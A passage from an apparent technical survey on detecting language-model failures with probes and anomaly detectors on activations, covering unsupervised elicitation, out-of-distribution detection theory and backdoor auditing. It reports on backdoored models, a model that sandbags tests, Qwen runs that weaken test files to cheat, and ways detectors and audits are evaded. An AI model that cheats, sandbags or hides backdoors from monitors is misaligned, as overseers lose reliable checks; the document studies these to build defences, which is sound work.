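These proofs show that such probes exist, but they don't show that training would find them or that a linear probe could represent them. To test what training does find, Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews and ran them through Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Before the words were added, PCA and k-means clustering on the differences identified whether reviews were positive. Afterward, both methods identified the added word and did no better than chance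 on the reviews. CCS found the word in many of its 50 runs, which differed only in the probe's random starting values.

In a more realistic test, the prompt said what a character called Alice thought of the review, and the unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. With a model fine-tuned to follow instructions, the methods predicted Alice's opinion only when the prompt repeated it several times. A salient distraction doesn't always mislead these methods. When the prompt only implied that Alice would answer wrongly about companies, almost half the CCS probes predicted Alice's answers, but PCA and k-means mostly stayed accurate.

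In one case reported by Farquhar and colleagues, every unsupervised method performed at about chance, while a probe trained on labels solved the task. They suggest that the information was present but not salient enough. However, they scored the labeled probe on its own training data, so it may have memorized some of the answers.

### Stress tests from 2026

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of methods on Llama 3.1 models. Some used no labels, including CCS, PCA on contrast pairs, and prompts that reuse the model's own earlier answers as examples. Another, an "easy-to-hard" probe, learned from labels on the simpler task of comparing the size of two numbers.

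Their first challenge was salient features unrelated to truth. The researchers altered a math prompt or one of its two proposed solutions in a way unrelated to correctness, and the methods had to pick the correct solution. When a professor in the prompt agreed with a randomly chosen solution, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation in one solution changed the accuracy of most methods by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2.

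They found the same problem in data to which they had added nothing. One dataset contained political statements labeled for accuracy and political leaning, and the two labels were uncorrelated. When the prompt was about accuracy, every method except ensembles of PCA probes gave answers that matched political leaning better than accuracy. Another dataset contained comments from news sites. When the prompt was about whether comments were sexually explicit, every method except the one reusing earlier answers gave answers that matched toxicity about as well as sexual explicitness, or better.

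These results fit the claim that unsupervised methods pick out the most salient features, but Canavan and colleagues inferred which features were salient from how much they interfered with the methods. Measuring each feature's share of the variance beforehand would have been a stronger test.

The second challenge, imbalanced training data, is closer to monitoring. The methods had to distinguish safe from malicious sequences of ten computer commands after training on sets that were 50%, 99% or 100% safe. With 99% or 100% safe data, only the easy-to-hard probe, which doesn't use this training data, scored above 0.75 AUROC. It scored 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model but 0.67 on the 8-billion-parameter one.

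Even these scores may be too high. A weaker model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones. A detector that perfectly recognized the weaker model's commands would therefore score 0.79 without detecting malice at all. According to Canavan and colleagues, the unsupervised methods did poorly even on balanced data, partly because of salient features such as answer length.

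Truth should be less salient in the activations when most claims in the training set are true or most are false. Suppose truth shifts activations by a fixed vector and a share q of the training claims is true. After CCS subtracts the averages, the variance due to truth is 4q(1 − q) times what it would be in a balanced set. That is 4% when one claim in 100 differs from the rest, and 0.04% when one in 10,000 does. In experiments on math problems, CCS and PCA did much worse than on balanced data when trained only on correct solutions, as expected, but at least as well when trained only on incorrect ones.

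For the third challenge, the researchers mixed math solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method should give confident scores to the math and uncertain scores to the politics. They measured the share of the total variance in scores that came from variation among the math scores. This share would be close to 100% for an ideal method and 50% if the two kinds of scores had the same distribution. It was below 60% for every method, even though some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the math. CCS mainly separated math from politics, and the method that reused the model's earlier answers classified liberal opinions as correct. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that the mixture was artificial, but a monitoring team's pool also contains cases that reviewers can't classify as failures or normal behavior.

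### Ensembles and easy labels

Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. The first is an ensemble that combines the scores of many probes, either random ones or the leading principal components, in the hope that some of them track truth. In the simplest version, each new probe's score is added if the probe agrees with the ensemble so far on more than half of the examples, and subtracted otherwise. The second remedy uses labels from the easy task, either by training one probe on the sum of the CCS loss and the error on easy examples, or by giving more weight to ensemble members that do well on those examples.

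The remedies sometimes helped, but none worked reliably. Ensembles of PCA probes prevented interference from political leaning but not from toxicity. On the mixture of math and politics, a PCA ensemble weighted by easy labels did poorly on the math itself. Rescaling the probes to give their scores equal variance should stop the most salient ones from dominating, but it lowered accuracy in the test with the professor.

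Part of the problem may be that the weighting favors better probes too weakly. It multiplies a probe's weight by e for every 0.1 increase in AUROC on the easy examples. If one of 256 probes had an AUROC of 0.9 and the others were all at 0.5, no better than chance at telling true from false, the better probe would get only about 18% of the total weight and the ensemble would mostly reflect the others.

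### Ten failures, all from coding

These experiments used no labels from the target task, whereas a monitoring team has a few. To see what a few labels can settle, return to the example with one feature that is active on every coding session and another that is active on every failure. This time, the million records include 50,000 coding sessions and 100 failures, half of them in coding. All ten labeled failures again come from coding sessions, and all the checked normal records come from ordinary chat. Four rules fit all the labels perfectly:

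| Rule for flagging a record | Flags a normal coding session? | Flags a failure outside coding? | Failures caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Yes | No | 50 | 49,950 |
| Failure | No | Yes | 100 | 0 |
| Code and failure | No | No | 50 | 0 |
| Code or failure | Yes | Yes | 100 | 49,950 |

One normal coding session and one failure outside coding, both correctly labeled, would eliminate all but the "failure" rule. More coding failures or normal chats wouldn't help choose between the four rules, because all of them already classify those examples correctly. For the same reason, every rule would score perfectly on held-out examples from the same sources.

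The team could easily find a normal coding session, since 100 randomly chosen records have a 99% chance of including at least one. But only one in 20,000 records contains a failure outside coding.

More unlabeled data can't help the team tell which rule is right, because the number of records with each combination of the two features is the same whichever rule is right. To rule any out using the pool, the team has to assume something about the labels. If it knows that fewer than 1% of records are failures, it can reject the two rules that flag 5% of traffic. Treating every unlabeled record as normal has a similar effect. But the "failure" rule flags 100 records in a million and the "code and failure" rule flags 50, and a team is unlikely to know the base rate well enough to choose between them. Treating the pool as normal would even favor the narrower rule, as in the example with hidden medical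 failures.

A real probe gives each feature a weight instead of choosing a rule. In the example at the start of this section, the shift was 10 for coding and 3 for the failure. In a 20-dimensional representation that keeps both, a difference-of-means probe that compares the ten failures with normal chats puts more than three times as much weight on coding as on the failure. At a 1% false-positive rate, it catches about half of the coding failures and almost none of the failures outside coding. Using the average of the whole pool as the normal mean barely helps, however large the pool, because only 5% of it is coding. But if the team compares the same ten failures with many checked normal coding sessions, the coding shift cancels, as topic does in a contrast pair. The probe then catches about 60% of coding failures and about 60% of the others.

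### Can a few more labels pick the right feature?

Very few labels may be enough to resolve the ambiguity if the team chooses the right records to label. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, give the example of training photos in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. A classifier could learn to recognize either the animal or the background, and the label for one photo of a cow in a desert would show which is right.

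Their method trains several classifiers on top of a shared network. Each must fit the labeled examples, while a penalty pushes their predictions on unlabeled data toward statistical independence. The researchers then label the unlabeled examples on which the classifiers disagree most and keep the classifier that gets the most right. Unlabeled data is therefore useful here for finding the examples whose labels would be most informative. In image tasks where a misleading feature matched every training label, this method did better with four extra labels than two fine-tuning methods did with 128. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) develop a related approach in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*.

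The cow in the desert was easy to find because the unlabeled photos included many such combinations. In the coding example, "code" and "failure" disagree on 50,000 records, but 49,950 of those are normal coding sessions. Labeling one of these sessions rules out "code" but leaves "code and failure", which disagrees with "failure" only on the 50 failures outside coding. If the failure feature were perfectly clean, the team could decide between the two remaining rules by labeling any one of those 50 records.

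With a failure that shifts activations by only 3, the outcome depends on how well the representation isolates it. Suppose the team reviews every record outside coding that scores more than 4 standard deviations above the normal average:

| Probe | Records to review | Failures among them |
|---|---|---|
| Exact failure direction | 38 | 8 |
| Ten failures compared with normal coding sessions, 20 dimensions | 35 | 5 |
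| The same comparison, 4,096 dimensions | 30 | Almost certainly none |

At 90 minutes a record, each of these reviews would take less than 60 hours. So the reply holds if the representation is small and keeps the failure direction, and if the failure shifts activations in the same direction outside coding as it does in coding.

The candidates also have to include the right feature, which no method can guarantee. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) examined such methods on image tasks. The best learning algorithm depended on the unlabeled data, and using the second-best algorithm lowered accuracy by up to 20 percentage points. Training more candidates did not solve the problem in practice.

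Finally, reviewers must be able to label the deciding records correctly. Farquhar and colleagues expect a language model to represent the beliefs of many people and groups, any of which could be mistaken for the model's own knowledge. A monitoring team similarly has to distinguish "failure" from "what reviewers recognize as failure". The two differ only on records that reviewers get wrong, so those reviewers' labels can never be evidence for the first over the second. In a related result, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that training a model with feedback based only on its behavior can't guarantee that it is honest, even if every judgment during training is correct.

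## Failures that lie outside the unlabeled data

A new kind of failure can be new in three ways. Its activations may lie far from any in the unlabeled pool, they may combine familiar features in a way that the pool never does, or they may look exactly like normal activations even though the model is misbehaving. Which detectors could catch it depends on which of these is true:

| Activations of the new failure | Probe trained on known failures | Anomaly score |
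|---|---|---|
| Far from the pool | Only if they also move along the probe's direction | Yes, if the distance stands out from ordinary variation |
| Familiar features, new combination | Only if the probe gives those features enough weight | Only if the score models features jointly |
| Same as normal activations | No | No |

### How far is far?

In the worked example, with 4,096 independent dimensions of standard deviation 1, a normal record's squared distance from the mean averages 4,096 and varies by about 91 from record to record. A failure that shifts activations by 10 adds only 100 to that average. At a 1% false-positive rate, a detector that flags large distances catches about 11% of such failures, while a probe built from ten labeled examples of the same failure caught 98%. The shift has to reach about 20 before distance alone catches 97%. An anomaly score can be computed without knowing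 the direction of the failure, but it includes the noise from every direction.

A failure can also combine features that each appear in the unlabeled pool, but never together. Suppose an agent reads stored passwords in 1% of its runs, while administering servers, and sends data to outside addresses in another 1%, while testing websites. A run that does both could be a theft. A detector that checks each feature separately would miss it, because each value is ordinary. One that checks pairs could flag it, but would also flag many harmless runs, because harmless activations will often contain pairs that the pool lacks. In the autoencoder that Tyagi and Heimersheim used, 408 latents are active on average, which makes about 83,000 active pairs per activation out of 134 million possible pairs.

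If a failure's activations have the same distribution as normal ones, every detector that uses only those activations flags the same share of both. More generally, if f₁ and f₀ are the densities of failures and normal records, recall can exceed the false-positive rate by at most

½ ∫ |f₁(x) − f₀(x)| dx

If 30% of failures leave a distinctive trace and the other 70% are distributed like normal records, recall at a 1% false-positive rate can't exceed 30.7%. More labels or a better encoder won't raise this limit. Raising it requires different evidence, such as another layer, later tokens or the transcript. Later tokens can help because a model that starts to misbehave halfway through a run may have ordinary activations until then.

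### How an encoder can hide a failure

An encoder fitted to normal data can make a failure that is far from the pool look normal. Suppose each normal activation has three numbers with mean 0 and standard deviations of 5, 2 and 0.1, so normal activations lie close to a plane. PCA with two components keeps the first two numbers, and its decoder fills in 0 for the third.

| Record | Activation | Encoding | Reconstruction | Squared error |
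|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | (5, 2, 0.1) | (5, 2) | (5, 2, 0) | 0.01 |
| Failure off the plane | (5, 2, 1) | (5, 2) | (5, 2, 0) | 1 |
| Failure far along the plane | (50, 2, 0.1) | (50, 2) | (50, 2, 0) | 0.01 |

The failure off the plane has the same encoding as the normal record, so every probe on the encoding gives them the same score, no matter how many labels it trained on. A probe on the raw activation could separate them easily, because the failure's third number is 1, which is ten standard deviations from the mean. The failure is also detectable from its reconstruction error, which is 100 times the normal average.

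The failure far along the plane has an ordinary reconstruction error, but its encoding is ten standard deviations from the mean, so a distance score on the encoding would flag it. Reconstruction error can also miss distant points when the encoder is nonlinear. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025) shows that an autoencoder can reconstruct points far from all its training data without any error.

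A team can therefore give its probe the encoding plus one extra number, the reconstruction error, which requires very few additional labels. This works well in three dimensions but less well in 4,096. If the encoder keeps 20 dimensions, the other 4,076 contribute to the error, and if each has a standard deviation of 1, a shift of 10 in one of them is again hard to detect. The error is most useful when the encoder reconstructs normal activations very accurately.

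Luo and colleagues used their diffusion model to move steered activations back onto the manifold. Steering adds a concept's direction to a model's activations to change its output. Strong steering pushes activations off the manifold and makes the text less fluent. The researchers mixed each steered activation with an equal share of noise, then used the diffusion model to remove the noise in 20 steps. This made the text more fluent at the same concept strength. The intended concept remained, so the correction doesn't erase everything unusual. But cleaning activations this way before probing them could remove whatever part of a failure normal activations never contain.

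The diffusion model's own error might reveal that part. Luo and colleagues suggest as future work that high diffusion loss might flag unusual activations, but no one appears to have published a test on language-model activations since. *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) cautions that diffusion models for images may reconstruct unfamiliar inputs as well as familiar ones, or better. Its method combines reconstruction error with a measure of how sensitive the model's intermediate features are, which raised average AUROC by about 6 percentage points over the strongest existing methods.

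### Low density depends on the coordinates

Another approach is to estimate the density of normal activations and flag low-density records. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) argues that this can fail even with a perfect estimate, because density depends on the coordinates used to describe a record.

Take a single number x that follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The density is 0.40 at x = 0 and 0.05 at x = 2, so a density score ranks the second point as more anomalous. Now describe each record by y = tanh(x), a function that squeezes large values together. No information is lost, because each y corresponds to exactly one x. The new density is

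p(y) = p(x) / |dy/dx|

At x = 0 the slope is 1 and the density stays at 0.40. At x = 2 the slope is 0.071 and the density rises to 0.76, so the two records swap places in the ranking.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that invertible changes of coordinates can produce any ranking of points by density. For any continuous score s(x) that stays above some positive number, stretching or squeezing a single coordinate by the factor p(x)/s(x) makes the new density equal s(x) everywhere. In two or more dimensions, a continuous, invertible change of coordinates can also swap the densities of any two points while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Training an encoder so that its outputs follow a standard normal distribution therefore doesn't guarantee that failures land in the tails.

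Both proofs assume that the density is positive everywhere in a convex space. They also allow coordinates designed to mislead, which a monitoring team wouldn't choose. Linear changes of coordinates, such as rescaling each dimension, preserve the density ranking because they multiply every density by the same factor. But moving from one layer of a model to the next is a nonlinear change, so the ranking may depend on which layer the team picks, even when both layers contain the same information about failure.

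Le Lan and Dinh also give an example that doesn't depend on specially designed coordinates. Nearly all the pixels in an image are shades of black, spread over a fairly wide range of values. About 1 in 1,000 is white, and 1 in 10,000 is one particular dark gray. The white pixels stand out to a viewer, but their values are packed so tightly that their density equals that of the black ones. A density score flags only the gray pixels. It could likewise miss a rare failure whose activations are nearly identical each time.

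Labels avoid the problem that density depends on the choice of coordinates. The best possible detector ranks records by f₁/f₀, the density of failures divided by the density of normal records. A change of coordinates divides both densities by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. Scoring by low f₀ alone amounts to assuming that failures are spread evenly over activation space, and whether they are depends on the coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh recommend making this assumption explicit by dividing f₀ by a chosen background density, though this requires a guess about where failures lie.

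Le Lan and Dinh also discuss a concurrent paper that assumes normal and anomalous data never overlap, and instead blames the failures of density scores on inaccurate density models. They reply that even slight random noise in the data makes the two overlap. For activations, the disagreement matters less than it seems, since a team has neither a perfect density model nor a guarantee that normal and anomalous activations don't overlap.

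A large distance in a classifier's feature space similarly doesn't prove that an input is unlike the training data. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) criticize methods that assume it does. They found that larger models and more data didn't remove the resulting errors.

### What normal records alone can teach

Out-of-distribution detection means detecting inputs from a distribution that was absent in training. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues asked when a learner trained only on normal data can succeed at it, and they extended the results to AUROC in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024). They count the learner as successful only if its error approaches that of the best available classifier as the number of normal records grows, for every combination of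 normal and anomalous distributions under consideration and any share of anomalies.

If the distributions of normal work and failures may overlap, no learner trained only on normal records can always find the classifier with the lowest error. Suppose that normal work and failures both produce a certain kind of record. The classifier with the lowest error labels these records normal when failures are rare and flags them when failures are common. The training data is the same in both cases because it contains only normal records, so the learner has no way to tell which classifier to choose.

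If a monitoring team knows that failures are rare, it gets the lowest error by never flagging the overlap, so it misses every failure there. The corresponding argument for AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate. Suppose a new failure could overlap with normal records in either of two regions. The best ranking puts the region that contains failures higher, but the team can't tell from normal data which region that is.

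Fang and colleagues proved a second impossibility result for distributions that never overlap. It holds when the available classifiers have a finite VC dimension, every point is flagged by at least one of them, and some of them accept infinitely many points as normal. Linear probes meet all three conditions. The difficulty arises because any finite sample leaves parts of activation space empty, and those parts could contain either unseen normal records or failures.

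Fang and colleagues also found conditions under which detection can succeed. One is that only finitely many inputs are possible and the learner can choose almost any classifier. Stored activations have finitely many possible values, but 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each allow 2^65,536 of them, so no team could collect enough records for this to help. Another condition applies when normal data follows one of finitely many known distributions. For each distribution, a single classifier must be close to the best possible both on normal records and on every kind of failure that might occur alongside them. In other words, one boundary around normal behavior must exclude every possible failure. They conclude that no detection method should be expected to work everywhere.

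*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) gives more optimistic results. It lets the number of records needed depend on the distribution instead of requiring one number for all distributions. Separation alone still does not make detection possible, which disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. But detection becomes possible if failures always lie at least a known distance τ from normal data. The learner accepts a new record within τ of any recorded normal one and flags all others. It never misses a failure, and its false alarms become rarer as the pool grows. Garov and Chaudhuri prove similar results for separated distributions when the normal or the anomalous density is sufficiently smooth.

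The required pool size depends heavily on dimension. In the worked example, even with a billion normal records, the nearest one to a typical new normal record is about 85 standard deviations away, so with any smaller τ the rule would flag nearly all normal traffic. In 20 dimensions, the nearest record is about 1.8 standard deviations away, so a gap of 3 would be wide enough for a typical record. A compact representation could therefore make the guarantee useful if it keeps failures apart from normal records. An encoder trained on normal data is not guaranteed to do this, as the plane example shows.

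These theorems assume the whole pool is normal and don't use labeled failures. Rigollet's bound uses labels, but it doesn't guarantee any improvement for points outside the pool's clusters.

### Models with a hidden second mode

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested anomaly detectors on language models with two ways of answering. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name from an "Alice-like" group and to follow a faulty rule when it contained a "Bob-like" name. The detectors learned normal behavior from easy questions that each contained one of four Alice-like names. They then had to tell the two groups apart on hard questions with names that weren't in their training data.

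The researchers tried several kinds of features, including raw activations, sparse autoencoder latents, and estimates of how much the model's answer would change if one replaced part of its activations. They combined these with scores such as distance from the trusted mean relative to spread, and the local outlier factor, which compares how crowded a record's neighborhood is with those of its neighbors. Averaged over detectors, the AUROCs were:

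| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Five kinds of arithmetic | 0.86–0.96 | 0.89–0.97 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.80 | Faulty rule not learned |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.74 | Faulty rule not learned |
| Science questions | 0.52 | Faulty rule not learned |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.53 |

On arithmetic, some detectors separated the two groups perfectly. On sentiment, both models had learned to switch rules, but the average detector did no better than chance. No combination of features and score worked across all models and tasks. The science questions were also severely imbalanced, with over 99% of the correct answers being "true" in the easy set and over 99% "false" in the hard one. A detector could easily flag that harmless change as an anomaly, much as Chen and colleagues' detector flagged unfamiliar but harmless text.

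The detectors may have responded to the faulty rule's context rather than to the rule itself. In an earlier version of the data, the prompts used only the names Alice and Bob, and most scores were higher, probably because the detectors responded to the unfamiliar name. Even with more names, AUROC was about as high on questions where the faulty rule gives the correct answer as on those where it doesn't. On one kind of arithmetic, detectors did well on Mistral even though the model had barely learned to behave differently. A monitor built this way could flag an unusual situation in which the model does nothing wrong.

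Changing the features had a limited effect on the results. One score counted the latents that were active on a new record but never on the trusted ones, so it couldn't recognize a new combination of familiar latents. Its results across tasks and layers still correlated at 0.99 with those of ordinary distance on raw activations. The estimates of effects on the answer were more independent, with a correlation of 0.60, and sometimes did modestly better than chance where activations did not.

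The distance between the two groups predicted success much better. No detector did well when the squared distance between the groups' centers was below 1% of the total variance, and few did badly when it was above 10%. In the worked example, a shift of 3 gives 0.2% and a shift of 10 gives 2.4%.

The study also tests density directly with a normalizing flow, a network that converts activations into a simple known distribution and so assigns each one a density. On Llama, flagging low density gave an average AUROC of 0.58, while distance from the trusted records in the flow's output gave 0.74. On addition, the corresponding figures were 0.48 and 0.99. The comparison is somewhat unfair to density, because the flow learned density from the original model, while the distance score used the fine-tuned model's trusted records.

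The detectors did better when they were given unlabeled test data as well as trusted records. The best method that used both looks for directions in which the test data varies more than the trusted data, and it reached 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama. But anomalies were not rare in this test data. Rare failures add so little variance that the method would need a huge pool to find them, as PCA did in the worked example.

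### When failures look more normal than normal records

A distance score can also rank failures backward. Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, used nine numbers per text to summarize how a small Qwen model's internal representations change from layer to layer. On hate speech, a linear classifier trained on labels reached an AUROC of 0.644 with these numbers. Distance from the non-hateful texts scored 0.444, so it ranked hateful texts as less anomalous than non-hateful ones more often than not. On ironic tweets, the classifier scored 0.614 and the distance score 0.435.

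A group's average squared distance from the normal mean equals the squared distance of its center from that mean plus the group's spread around its center. In Saghir's examples, the anomalous texts had a more distant center but a tighter spread, and the tighter spread lowered the average more than the distant center raised it. In the worked example, a shift of 10 in the center adds 100 to the average squared distance. If the failures' standard deviation is also 1.2% smaller in every dimension, the reduced spread subtracts the same amount, so their average squared distance is no greater than that of normal records.

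Saghir re-examined ten earlier evaluations and found no clear reversals. Five scores were clearly above chance and five were inconclusive. A team could correct a backward score if it knew the score was backward, but finding out would require labeled failures of the kind it is trying to discover. Saghir also found that text length can make a detector look much better than it is. One existing method, adapted to read prompts, scored 0.919 on spam but 0.530 once spam and normal messages had similar lengths.

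### Looking beyond a single activation

Two methods from 2026 test whether the model is computing its answer in the usual way, rather than whether its activations lie in an unusual region. Both use more information than the activations alone, so the limit on overlapping distributions doesn't apply to them.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) make many small random changes to a model's weights and record how well each changed model predicts the original model's answers to a new input and to a set of trusted examples. If the new answer comes from the same internal process as the trusted ones, its prediction error should rise and fall with theirs. A low correlation suggests a different process.

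They tested this on backdoors, which are behaviors a model is trained to show only when a trigger appears. In one, Gemma 2 2B responded with a hateful phrase whenever a short biography in the prompt indicated that the user was a software engineer. Such a biography is not unusual in itself, so this resembles a new combination more than an off-manifold failure. Distance from normal activations had an AUROC of 0.554, the reconstruction error of a type of autoencoder had 0.454, and their method had 0.982. Their method also had a perfect score on a model trained to make its activations look normal when the trigger appeared, where the two baselines scored 0.660 and 0.365.

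The hateful phrase was always the same, so a text filter could have caught it too, and subtler misbehavior may be harder to catch. The method also takes much more compute than a distance score. Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to check records already flagged by a monitor that needs less compute, but that monitor would then have to catch the failure.

Activation-matched fine-tuning instead compares two models. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, start with a suspect model and a public model they assume to be clean. They proceed in three steps:

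1. Run the suspect model on about 10,000 ordinary, unlabeled prompts and record its activations.
2. Fine-tune the clean model to produce the same activations on those prompts.
3. Run both models on new prompts and score each prompt by how much their activations differ, added up over layers.

If the ordinary prompts never trigger the hidden behavior, the clean model doesn't learn it, and the two models should diverge when a trigger appears. The suspect model's activation could lie in the middle of the normal range and still get a high score, because the score compares it with what the clean model computes for the same prompt.

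Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of ten prompts for each suspect model. The prompts covered ordinary topics, plus a few that the researchers placed near the triggers. For all eight models with backdoors, relevant groups ranked well above chance. One model quoted the villain Voldemort when users expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter scored 6 standard deviations above the normal average, so an auditor could have found the topic without knowing the trigger.

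Results for other hidden behaviors varied. A model that deliberately did badly on tests was easy to identify. For a model trained to cheat on coding tasks, the one relevant group ranked first, but nearly all of that model's additional training was about grading, so the ranking might reflect that subject rather than the cheating. Political censorship in two Chinese models left a much weaker signal, and for DeepSeek, no relevant group reached the top ten.

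The method is meant for auditing a model. Its results are scores for whole groups of prompts, so they don't show how well it would monitor individual records or what recall it would have at a low false-positive rate. Haselhorst and colleagues also measured activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, so they could miss a behavior that starts later.

They argue that an attacker can't hide a backdoor from the method without weakening the backdoor. In their test on the Harry Potter model, training the suspect model to resemble the clean one did weaken the backdoor. But one version still responded to 48% of triggers, while the group that mentioned Harry Potter fell from first place to 31st. An auditor reading only the top ten groups would have missed that group.

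The ordinary prompts must also not trigger the behavior, but some prompts in a large unlabeled pool might. If 1 prompt in 10,000 triggers it, a random sample of 10,000 has a 63% chance of including at least one. The clean model could then start to learn the behavior it is supposed to expose. Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge that the signal would vanish if the behavior were common in the sample, but they didn't measure how many examples this would take. Keenan and colleagues tested a contaminated trusted set and found that performance declined only gradually as the share of examples containing the trigger rose to 5%.

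## Whether a detector built on known failures catches new ones

A probe trained on one kind of failure learns a direction in activation space, so it catches another kind only if that kind shifts activations partly in the same direction. In the worked example reduced to 20 dimensions, with ten labeled failures and a shift of 3 standard deviations, the probe catches 65% of failures of the labeled kind at a 1% false-positive rate. If a new kind shifts activations just as far but at 60 degrees to the known direction, the probe catches about 17% of those failures. At 90 degrees it catches about 1%, the same rate at which it flags normal records, and at larger angles the new failures tend to score below normal records.

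An anomaly detector doesn't favor the direction of the known failures, but it also doesn't use the labels. Semi-supervised anomaly detection tries to add them.

### An anomaly detector that uses labels

The best-known method of this kind is Deep SAD. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, designed it without the cluster assumption for anomalies, because anomalies need not resemble each other. A neural network φ maps each record to a point, and training pulls the points for unlabeled records toward a fixed center c while pushing labeled anomalies away. With n unlabeled records xᵢ and m labeled anomalies zⱼ, it minimizes

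(1/(n + m)) · ( Σᵢ ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖² + η Σⱼ 1/‖φ(zⱼ) − c‖² )

plus a penalty on large network weights. The number η sets how much the labels count, and the anomaly score is the distance from c. Any failures hidden in the unlabeled pool get pulled toward the center along with everything else.

Before this stage, Ruff and colleagues train an autoencoder and use its encoder to initialize φ. *Deep Variational Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* (2019) argues that Deep SAD works well mainly because of this pre-training. If so, most of the benefit comes from the learned representation rather than from how the method uses labels.

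The tests used image collections with ten classes. One class was normal, one supplied the labeled anomalies, and all nine non-normal classes appeared as anomalies in testing. With few labels, an ordinary classifier did poorly on new kinds of anomaly, while Deep SAD did best on the most complex collection. Every method got worse as the researchers added more anomalies to the unlabeled data. Detection improved when the labels covered more kinds of anomaly.

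Ruff and colleagues conclude that a team with some labels should always use them, but they report averages over all nine anomaly classes, including the labeled one. If the labels raised AUROC by 0.45 on that class and changed nothing on the other eight, the average would rise by 0.05. An average can also conceal worse detection of one class if detection of others improves.

### Labeled anomalies that hide other kinds

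Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*, looked at each kind separately. They trained detectors on normal data alone, then trained versions that also had labeled anomalies of one kind, and compared recall at the same target false-positive rate. They used six detectors, including Deep SAD, on clothing photos, satellite data and radio signals. These are their main examples for Deep SAD:

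| Normal data | Labeled anomalies | Effect on recall |
|---|---|---|
| Photos of tops | Shirts, which look like tops | Rose on shirts and similar clothes such as pullovers; stayed level or fell sharply on dissimilar items such as boots |
| Normal radio signals | One kind of misuse close to normal signals | Rose from almost 0 to over 93% on that kind and a close relative; fell by more than 50% on two others |
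| Photos of tops | Sneakers, which look unlike tops | Rose to at least 80% on sneakers, sandals, boots and bags; changed little on other items |
| Normal radio signals | One kind of misuse far from normal signals | Changed little |

The harm appeared when the labeled anomalies resembled normal data and the new anomalies resembled neither. Mixing shirts and sneakers in the training set helped with most kinds of anomaly, but recall on trousers fell at all three mixing ratios that Ye and colleagues tried.

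Deep SAD's loss suggests a reason. A labeled anomaly at a distance of 10 from the center adds only 0.01 to the second sum, so moving it farther out barely reduces the loss. One at a distance of 0.5 adds 4. To push that anomaly out while keeping normal records close, the network has to amplify the features that separate them and shrink the rest. A new anomaly that differs from normal records only in the shrunken features then moves toward the center.

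Two numbers are enough to show the trade-off. Suppose both vary independently among normal records with standard deviation 1. A known failure shifts the first number by 2, and a new failure shifts the second by 4. At a total false-positive rate of at most 1%, recall is:

| Detector | Known failure | New failure |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the normal mean | 20% | 87% |
| First number only, as a well-trained probe would use it | 37% | 1% |
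| Flag if either detector fires, with 0.5% allowed to each | At least 28% | At least 81% |

Running the two detectors side by side loses some recall on the known failure but keeps most of it on the new one. In the worked example with 4,096 dimensions, dividing the allowance between them reduces recall even less. Recall falls from 98% to 97% for a probe built from ten failures with a shift of 10, and from 97% to 95% for a distance score on new failures with a shift of 20. The distance score still misses most new failures with smaller shifts.

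Nobody appears to have tried the experiment from Ye and colleagues on language-model activations, but a subtle failure would probably meet their condition for harm. In the worked example, a normal record typically lies 64 standard deviations from the mean, so a failure with a shift of 10 is close to normal data by any ordinary measure of distance. *Reimagining Anomalies* (2024) reports a similar bias in a plain classifier, which learned to separate normal images from blue anomalous digits and had trouble with anomalies of other colors.

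### Successful cheating and failed attempts

A kind of failure can be new to a detector even if reviewers would see it as the same misbehavior as a known one. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 173,561 runs of Qwen3-8B trying to solve programming problems. In one version of the task, the model could edit the visible test file as well as its own solution, so it could cheat by weakening the tests. The attempt failed if another test still caught the error.

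The researchers labeled the runs in two ways. Under the "behavior" label, a run was positive if its final files contained a shortcut, whether or not the shortcut worked. Under the "success" label, the run also had to pass the visible tests and fail a hidden set. A GPT-5.4 grader judged most runs. To stop detectors from relying on which problems invite cheating, the researchers compared only runs on the same problem when computing AUROC, and they tested on problems that did not appear in training.

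When the model could edit the tests, activation-based detectors trained on successes scored 0.88 to 0.99 at detecting successes but only 0.13 to 0.65 at detecting all attempts. When trained on behavior instead, the same detectors scored at least 0.96 on attempts.

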